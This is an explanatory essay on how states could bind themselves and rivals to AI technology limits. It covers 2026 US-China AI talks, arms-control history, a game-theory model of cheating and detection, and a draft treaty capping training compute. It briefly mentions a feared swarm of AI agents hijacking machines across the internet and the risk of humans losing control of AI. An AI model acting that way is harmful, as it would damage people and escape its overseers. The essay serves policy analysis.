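# Binding national security states to technology limits, and retaliating against states that do not enforce them

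## What it means to bind a national security state

States have accepted limits on military technology for more than a century. Treaties have restricted the tonnage of battleships, the number of nuclear missile launchers and the possession of chemical and biological weapons, with results ranging from good to very poor. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for AI development to slow down, and the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI risks. By early December the two governments had not agreed on any numerical limit and had no way to verify one.

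A national security state is a state whose military, intelligence and executive bodies have broad secret powers to act against threats. The term also refers to those bodies. Binding such a state to a limit means making breaches visible enough, and their consequences serious enough, that its government usually keeps to the limit even when it would prefer not to.

### Why the state is a special case

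The government that writes an intelligence agency's limits is also the government the agency serves. The agency's inspectors usually answer to the same president or party leadership, and a vote or a classified legal opinion that few people ever read can change a rule that gets in the way. By contrast, when a government limits what a chemical plant may discharge into a river, the plant controls neither the inspector who samples the water nor the court that hears the case.

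Secrecy makes a national security state harder to bind, because courts, legislators and rival states can object only to conduct they know about. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required agencies to get a court order before wiretapping people inside the country for intelligence purposes. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international communications without such orders. The public learned of this only in December 2005, from a newspaper. The administration then argued that the president's war powers had allowed the interceptions.

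That argument is a form of the plea of necessity, the claim that a government may set a rule aside when the nation's safety depends on doing so. Many treaties allow for this plea in advance. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it judges for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Leaders make the plea most readily when they believe that a technology could decide a war.

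States still keep to many limits because officials fear prosecution under a later government, legislators can cut budgets, allies can withdraw help, and rivals can respond in kind. How far these pressures offset the advantage of breaking a limit is an empirical question, and the answer varies by technology.

### Binding oneself and binding each other

A state binds itself through domestic law, which its own courts, auditors and legislature enforce. States bind each other through agreements, whose enforcement depends mostly on what the other parties will do if one cheats, since no world court can send police into a defence ministry.

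With AI, the two bonds depend on each other more than they did with missiles. Private companies build most frontier systems, the most capable at a given time. A president who promises a foreign rival that no one in the country will train a system above a certain size therefore needs a domestic law that holds companies to that limit. But if the law exempts the state's own military laboratories, the rival has little reason to treat it as restraint.

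Limits also differ in kind. A technology cap is a numerical ceiling on a technology or on something needed to make it, such as warships, launchers or computing power. A guardrail is a rule about how a technology may be built or used, such as keeping a human in charge of strikes. Outsiders can sometimes count what a cap covers, such as missile silos, which show up in satellite photographs. Those photographs don't show whether an officer or a program chose a target, so a guardrail on military use is generally harder to check from abroad. But it is also easier to accept, because no one has to give up equipment.

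A violating party is a state that accepted a limit and whose government breaks it, for instance by running a forbidden project in a military laboratory. A non-enforcing state either has not accepted the limit or has accepted it but does not impose it on those within its territory. A country that never signed and rents out its data centres to anyone is non-enforcing, and so is a signatory whose regulator ignores a company that exceeds the limit. The difference matters when other states choose a response, because a violating party has broken a promise and a state that never joined has not. Some cases are hard to classify, because a government that quietly encourages a "private" project looks from outside much like one that is merely lax.

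### Compute and AI chips

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. That total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

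More training compute has generally produced more capable systems, and more compute after training lets a developer run more copies of a system or have each copy work on a problem for longer. Proposals to limit AI often focus on the specialised chips that supply this compute because they are physical goods made by a few manufacturers, and large clusters of them need buildings and a great deal of electricity. But better training methods get more capability out of each FLOP, so a ceiling fixed in FLOP permits more capable systems every year unless someone lowers it.

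### The events of 2026

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Pressure for measures stronger than talks came from the AI industry.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for an immediate slowdown in the development of frontier models. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, who run competing developers, endorsed it. Amodei said he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could take over the internet with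 a lasting network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes Amodei's plan, which had a part for companies and a part for states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The leading companies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. Amodei ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop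 better versions of themselves, would be harder still.

Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. The two are more alike in motive than in how they would work. Missiles can be counted, but the rate at which AI systems improve one another has no settled unit and is hard to observe from outside the data centre. A speed limit would also need China's cooperation more than any other country's, yet on the day Amodei made this argument, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China.

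The call did not bind any government. Its one immediate commitment concerned evaluators inside companies, and company heads cannot make promises for an intelligence agency or an army. Berkowitz quotes the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for concentrating power with Anthropic. ABC News listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and pushback from President Donald Trump among the obstacles. Heck also asked for a national law that would require testing and let the government block unsafe models, but Congress has so far not passed any of the frontier AI bills before it.

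Later that month Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, made a three-day state visit to Washington. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a channel between the two governments for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese State Council's version, which appears beside the American one in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has the same two commitments under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis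 communications. It found no major breakthrough but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

Neither commitment limits anything. Each side can exchange views in a dialogue and still build what it likes, and an incident channel helps once something has gone wrong. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a meeting of the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on 11 November.

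Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Washington had tightened its chip export rules three days earlier, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described fresh friction over AI chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing two different rules. One is that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and the other is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

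A drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle would break the version that says "any" but might satisfy the one that says "major." "Involved" is also vague, since an officer who approves two hundred targets in a minute is involved in some sense. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not resolve these ambiguities. It reports that Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. On the available evidence, the understanding outlines a guardrail but does not define the conduct it covers. It does not cap the power of AI systems, military or civilian, and neither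 government has announced a way to verify compliance.

Other events in Shenzhen that day suggest there was little appetite for anything firmer. Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), it pledged dialogue on nuclear risks but included no timetable or plan for arms control talks, and Putin said it would not force countries to comply. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arms, had expired in February. That left no caps in force between the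 countries with the two largest arsenals, even though nuclear weapons are the field where caps have been used longest.

The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump told Fox News that he expected to see Xi there, the Russian news site Life.ru reported on 5 December in *Трамп анонсировал встречу с Си Цзиньпином на саммите G20 в Майами* (2026). AI will compete with trade for time at the meeting, because the tariff truce between the two countries runs out on 10 January 2027 and AsiaOne expected the leaders to decide its future there.

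### From a limit to a response

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap, for example that no one in either country may train a system with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Four more things would have to follow before this written limit restrained anyone.

Each country would need a law that imposes the cap on companies and on its own agencies, because a summit statement alone would not make a company or a military laboratory change its plans. Both would also need input control, which means restricting or tracking what a technology is made from (here, AI chips), because otherwise anyone with enough unrecorded hardware could ignore the law. They would need verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to the limit. They would also need to have a response ready for a breach. Retaliation is any penalty imposed for a violation or a failure to enforce, ranging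 from suspended benefits to force.

A weakness in one part of enforcement undermines the others. Without good records of chips, inspectors do not know which buildings to visit. If inspectors produce only doubtful evidence, a government will hesitate to retaliate, and a rival that expects this hesitation has less reason to obey. Enforcement must also be fast enough to prevent breakout, which means leaving or breaking a limit quickly enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. In the example above, the cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the cap, and a cluster ten times as large would need 29. If detecting the larger run and agreeing on a response took two months, the response would come after the run had finished.

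## Why rivals would accept a limit, and why they rarely do

Arms races are expensive and often leave the balance of power about the same. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, about 2.2 percent of output. Two rivals that match each other weapon for weapon could both stop at the same point, keep the same balance and save the money.

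Governments have also had other motives for accepting limits. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several at once, as the Nixon administration did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and that both feared such challenges could make war between them more likely. The United States and China might similarly be drawn to an AI limit that also held third countries back.

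With so many reasons to agree, the rarity of agreements needs explaining. A simple game supplies part of the explanation.

### The race as a repeated game

Two states have agreed to a limit. In each period, say a year, each either keeps it or cheats. A state gets R if both keep the limit, T while it cheats undetected, and P if both race, with T > R > P. The worst outcome for a state is to keep the limit while its rival cheats. The formula below leaves this outcome out, but fear of it is why governments, before they sign, want a way to catch each other cheating.

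A state values the next period at δ times the present one, where δ lies between 0 and 1. If it cheats, its rival finds out with probability p in each period. Detection ends the limit for good, and both sides race from the next period on.

A state that always keeps the limit receives R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1−δ). Call the value of cheating V. The cheat gets T now. In the next period either the limit has collapsed, which is worth P/(1−δ), or the cheat is still undetected and in the same position as before:

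V = T + δ[pP/(1−δ) + (1−p)V]

Solving for V gives [T + δpP/(1−δ)] / [1−δ(1−p)]. Keeping the limit pays if R/(1−δ) is at least this much. Multiplying out both denominators and collecting terms leaves δp(R−P) ≥ (1−δ)(T−R), or

p ≥ (1−δ)(T−R) / [δ(R−P)]

The required detection rate rises with the gain from cheating, T−R, and falls with the benefit of the limit over a race, R−P. It also rises as leaders care less about the future.

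Retaliation can add to the cost of getting caught. Let S be a one-off penalty that arrives on detection, on top of the end of the limit. The condition becomes

p ≥ (1−δ)(T−R) / {δ[(R−P) + (1−δ)S]}

The table sets R = 3 and P = 1 throughout.

| Case | T | δ | S | Lowest p that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rivalry | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Crisis that shortens horizons | 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.67 |
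| Technology that could decide a war | 25 | 0.9 | 0 | above 1, so impossible |
| The same, with a penalty | 25 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.61 |
| Crisis, with a penalty | 5 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.13 |

In an ordinary rivalry, inspectors can deter cheating even if they miss it in eight years out of nine. In a crisis, they must catch it six times as often, or in two years out of three, even though the weapons and the inspectors are the same. When T is 25, no inspection can deter cheating, because a state that is certain to be caught still gains 22 in the first period and loses only 18 in benefits from the limit.

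A penalty of 20 makes that case feasible again, although the required detection rate of 0.61 a year is demanding. The same penalty helps more in the crisis, where it cuts the required rate from 0.67 to 0.13, because a short-sighted leader cares more about a loss next year than about a benefit that would have lasted decades.

### What the game omits

In the game, a state that keeps the limit never faces a false accusation. Suppose instead that it sets off an alarm in a fraction f of periods, and that its rival cannot tell false alarms from true ones. Without a penalty, the condition becomes p ≥ f + [1−δ(1−f)](T−R) / [δ(R−P)]. A false alarm rate of 5 percent raises the minimum p in the ordinary case from 0.11 to 0.21, and the limit would collapse after about twenty years on average even if nobody cheated. Coe and Vaynman also note that false positives make a deal harder to sustain, because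 a state that complies may still be punished.

The game also assumes that detected cheating is punished. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, observes that a conditional pause between AI companies would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about one another, which companies seldom do. Governments have intelligence agencies to interpret such evidence, but they may not want to act on it either. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids confronting violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If inspectors detect cheating half the time and the other government acts on one detection in five, the effective p is 0.10, slightly too low even for the ordinary case. Governments also have reason to hold back because sanctions hurt the state that imposes them and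 force may start a war.

Real rivals are also unequal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A limit that freezes the current order has a lower R for the state that is behind. If R is 1.5 for that state and everything else is as in the ordinary case, the leader would have to detect its cheating with probability 0.78. Better terms for the weaker side can therefore reduce the amount of inspection needed.

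### What inspection gives away

Nothing in the argument so far prevents two governments from raising p as high as they need. A state can prove that it is keeping a limit by letting the other side look everywhere, so fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms races continue. Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also expose secrets that help an attacker.

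In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and the other watches it. The watching state can offer better terms in return for restraint, or it can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or an attack. Opening up to inspectors raises the chance that they will detect arming, but it may also improve the watching state's prospects in a conflict. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to keep the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the other state would rather exploit what it has learned than honour the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no agreement is possible. An online appendix extends the main results to the case where both sides can arm.

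Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed no useful secrets, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In the simple game above, there is a case in which no p suffices, because a state that cheats gets a full period at T even when detection is certain. Coe and Vaynman instead assume periods so short that little arming happens before the rival can react. AI may be closer to the simple game, because a large cluster could finish a forbidden training run before others detected it and responded.

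Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from three rivalries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this largely to fear for the regime's survival. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces big enough to hide weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites of this kind. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. High-level American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

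Between the world wars, the great powers capped large warships without requiring inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same powers never agreed on caps for aircraft or armies. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and conscription gave governments a ready supply of soldiers, so only inspectors on the ground could have verified them. Allied supervisors had already checked such caps in Germany after 1919, and even the French admitted that it worked. But Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. If France found out, it might stop believing Britain's guarantee against a German attack.

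Cold War talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman credit to satellites that had since made silos visible. Satellites could not reliably track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the first round of negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but American policymakers then concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The second round, from 1985 to 1987, produced a narrower scheme that allowed access to one production plant and used a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

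Military spending in these three settings makes up almost 40 percent of the world total over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much the trade-off contributed to them. A change in Soviet leadership may also explain the INF case, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and wanted better relations with the West.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its opponents want to undermine it. "Impossible" is too strong, given that hostile superpowers signed SALT I. But after political changes at home, Japan and Germany abandoned naval treaties that anyone could verify. Monitoring seems to explain which limits rivals can sign better than how long those limits last.

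### Dual-use technology and the verdict on AI

Most military technology has civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it (integration). Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and closer inspection exposes more secrets when integration is high.

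The two political scientists classified 24 weapon technologies. Because some changed over time, these made 29 episodes, running in some cases up to 2020.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with varied monitoring | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: talks but no agreement |

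Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Only one of its five episodes produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. The talks on anti-satellite weapons show how cooperation fails there. In 1978 Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans refused, but found no way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could create an unacceptable risk.

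Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 episodes, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. They coded the episodes themselves, and five episodes are little evidence for a law about the dead zone. A technology's category can also change. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles, but by the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets were visibly different. Vaynman and Volpe think this divergence, more than better satellites, removed the dual-use obstacle to SALT, a shift in emphasis from Vaynman's earlier work with Coe.

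They expect AI to fall in the dead zone and conclude that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with any signs of its purpose buried in the code. AI is also likely to become part of so many weapons and products that a government would hesitate to show that code to anyone. They advise states to manage behaviour through guardrails on use instead of capping capabilities. The drawback, they acknowledge, is that others can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

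This verdict is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies, and it applies most directly to limits that treat military and civilian AI differently. A compute cap could apply to both, so inspectors would not need to know what a system was for. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so their results do not test this kind of limit. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and watched for violations from outside, but would have lost the economic value of cars and lorries. Neither the footnote nor the model establishes when such a loss is worth accepting. A broad compute cap raises the same question because it would delay any medical or economic gains that larger systems might bring.

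Enforcing a cap, even one that applied to everyone, could still expose secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work inside laboratories and data centres and question employees. They could hardly avoid learning about training methods that companies and armies want to protect. It is still unclear whether technical tools can reduce this exposure. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), they think that verification could allow more cooperation between the two countries.

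### Whether the AI race is this game at all

The reasoning above assumes that a state gains by cheating while its rival complies. Some writers reject this for advanced AI, because both sides would lose if humans lost control of it. An article on the website China-US Focus points out that the effects of an uncontrolled system would cross borders and alliances. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

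Suppose that each period of cheating adds a probability c of losing control of AI, and that a government values that loss at −100. In the ordinary case, cheating is then worth 5 − 100c, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once c exceeds 2 percent. But if undetected cheating is worth 25 before counting this risk, restraint is better only when c exceeds 22 percent. People who agree that losing control would be a catastrophe can still disagree about whether cheating is worthwhile, because they differ over how likely that loss is and how much a winner would gain.

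Some expect that gain to be enormous. A Lawfare essay describes winning the race as a possible route to unassailable military dominance and coming second as possible annihilation, though it also calls the race misguided.

If the danger is great enough to remove the temptation to race while the other side holds back, the rivals are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. If one side races, however, the other may still do best to race too, because holding back alone would leave much of the danger in place and make it militarily weaker. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, therefore makes restraint conditional on each side's confidence that the other is also constrained. She argues that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust.

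The reply to the optimists is that leaders must first believe in the danger, because they act on their own estimate of c. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a familiar story in which the risk becomes obvious, the US government "wakes up" and a treaty with China becomes politically possible. By September 2026, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The same month, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country saw the other as the problem.

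American officials have mostly talked as though there were a prize to win. In clips played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States wants to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says it cannot lose "the AI arms race". The administration also uses this language to justify more energy production and less regulation, so it is weak evidence of what officials privately believe. The lack of an agreed cap is just as ambiguous, because governments in an assurance game would also race if they distrusted each other.

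In an assurance game, good information about the other side may be enough to sustain a limit, but if leaders still expect to gain a lot by cheating, they also need to expect a penalty. Neither government can be sure how the other sees the race, so a limit that relied on shared fear alone would be risky.

### Competition beneath a limit

Even a limit that both sides keep will not end the rivalry, and some proposals start from that assumption. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, wants the United States and China to govern risks separately from their competition over capabilities. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Washington has a security interest in cooperating on AI safety even if it does not slow its own development.

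A stricter limit would also leave room to compete. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, defines "capability restraint" as the ability to steer and hold back AI capabilities when safety requires it. A ceiling on training compute restrains only one source of capability, and would give developers more reason to seek better algorithms, collect better data or run more copies of existing systems. A government might also build up chip factories and power supplies in case the limit collapsed, which would make a later breakout faster.

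This remaining competition can make a limit easier to sign, because each side may hope to do better in the areas left open. Maurer lists advantage among the purposes of arms control, which is consistent with this. But the competition also uses up some of the savings that made the limit worth keeping. If R falls from 3 to 2 in the ordinary case, the required detection rate rises from 0.11 to 0.33. The naval treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, while the same governments kept arming in other ways.

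## Choosing what to limit

Governments that accept a limit keep competing in whatever it does not cover, so the choice of what to cap matters as much as the level of the cap. A quantity is suitable if outsiders can count it without entering secret buildings and if it rises and falls with the danger the parties want to limit. It should also be hard to replace with something of equal military benefit, and capping it should have little effect on ordinary users of the technology. Few quantities meet all these conditions. Missile launchers, which the United States and the Soviet Union capped in 1972, were easy to count, but both countries could make up for the cap by putting more warheads on each missile.

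### Launchers and warheads under SALT I

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a treaty on missile defences and the *Interim Agreement* (1972), a five-year agreement on offensive missiles. The *Interim Agreement* capped launchers, the silos on land and tubes on submarines that hold long-range missiles. Neither side could start building new silos after 1 July 1972, which froze the United States at 1,054 and the Soviet Union at 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States could have up to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, but any tubes beyond 656 and 740 respectively had to replace older launchers. The Soviet Union got the higher ceilings because the United States had more warheads and more accurate missiles, as the OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history, explains.

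Each government could check launchers with its own satellites. The agreement did not limit warheads, which sit inside the nose of a missile where satellites cannot count them. It also left out bombers and expressly allowed both sides to modernise their missiles. Both sides used this freedom to deploy multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads to separate targets.

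The table adds up the land-based and submarine-launched missiles in the yearly estimates from Norris, Arkin and Cochran's *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*. It leaves out bombers.

| End of year | US launchers | US missile warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1,710 | 3,108 | 1,918 | 1,873 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
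| 1980 | 1,646 | 7,040 | 2,388 | 6,912 |

By the end of 1977, the year the agreement's five-year term ran out, the United States had more than doubled its missile warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs later. Its launcher count rose at first because the agreement let both sides finish launchers they were already building. But from 1977 to 1980, its warheads nearly doubled while its launchers fell slightly.

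The Soviet figures are uncertain. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, assumed that every Soviet missile with MIRVs carried a full load, though they thought this unlikely. The Pentagon's lower counts, which include bomber weapons, show the same trend, rising from 5,700 to 9,200 for the United States and from 2,500 to 6,000 for the Soviet Union between mid-1972 and January 1980.

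SALT I left both sides free to switch to MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads, and according to the Pentagon history, arms racing was "in fact exacerbated". The agreement did not cause the switch, since the first American MIRVs went on alert in August 1970, before SALT I was signed. One such missile can destroy several enemy silos, so MIRVs favour whichever side strikes first. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes the massive American build-up that followed the growth in Soviet warheads.

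Choosing a better unit was also hard. In August 1974 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, asked whether the United States could accept a Soviet lead in total launchers in return for an American lead in launchers with MIRVs. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, rejected the idea. He thought accuracy and throw weight (the payload a missile can lift) mattered more, because the American Poseidon missile had MIRVs but could not destroy a hardened silo.

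### Candidates for an AI limit

Negotiators on AI would face a similar choice among imperfect units. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that draws on all the main candidates. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want to halt, possibly for decades, progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their assessment of the risk is contested, but a milder limit would raise the same design problems.

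The draft treaty mainly limits total training FLOP, which lets people keep using existing systems. Satellites can't observe FLOP, so inspectors have to work out the total from the chips and their hours of use, or from the developer's records. Developers can also get around the cap with better training methods, much as states used MIRVs to put more warheads on a limited number of missiles. Or they can spend more compute on inference, which means running a trained model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments might then have to monitor inference as well, although dangerous amounts of it might need large clusters that inspectors already monitor. Barnett also co-wrote the draft treaty, so the two works are not independent.

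A limit on the number of chips held in one place applies to physical hardware. It supports a training cap because a small cluster would take too long to complete a forbidden run. It fails if developers learn to split one run efficiently among many small sites (distributed training). Small sites are also much harder to find than large ones.

Chip production is easier to count than chips already in use, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. A production cap would not affect chips already sold, but Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years, so the stock would shrink gradually. The cap would have to limit total computing capacity instead of the number of chips, or manufacturers could stay under it and still add capacity by making each chip faster. It would also affect hospitals and online shops, which need some of the same chips as a laboratory training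 a frontier system.

A limit on tested capabilities would target the danger most directly. A treaty could, for example, forbid any system that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by capability, but nobody can predict with confidence what a system will be able to do before it exists. Tests can therefore detect a dangerous system only after the developer has built it. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The largest open models fit into about a terabyte of storage, so a government that deleted one could not prove to a rival that no copy survived. In the draft, tests therefore supplement the compute cap, and officials can pause a permitted run if the system shows worrying abilities.

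Bans on research target the better methods that undermine the other limits. They restrict what people do, so there is no quantity to count. A few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a different approach to AI, and satellites would detect little sign of them. It is also hard to define which research to ban, since a technique for training a medical system may improve general systems too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But as AI systems take over research, Barnett notes, rules aimed at human researchers will restrain much less of the work.

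### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft gives the United States and China the first two seats on an Executive Council, which acts by consensus. A technical body below it runs the monitoring and can propose new limits.

| What the draft limits | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model after its initial training | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
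| Smaller training runs | Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Training runs below that level | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Chips in one cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Chip production | No figure | Tracking of all new AI chips; the council may set a yearly limit |
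| Research on general training methods, distributed training, and AI chip design and manufacture | No figure | Controlled or prohibited |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, they would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size could easily do a small run, but a forbidden run would take too long to be practical.

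That protection depends on keeping small clusters from working together. A hundred of them could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if combining them caused no loss of efficiency. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a fast network connection or work together on a task, and it forbids owners from moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring.

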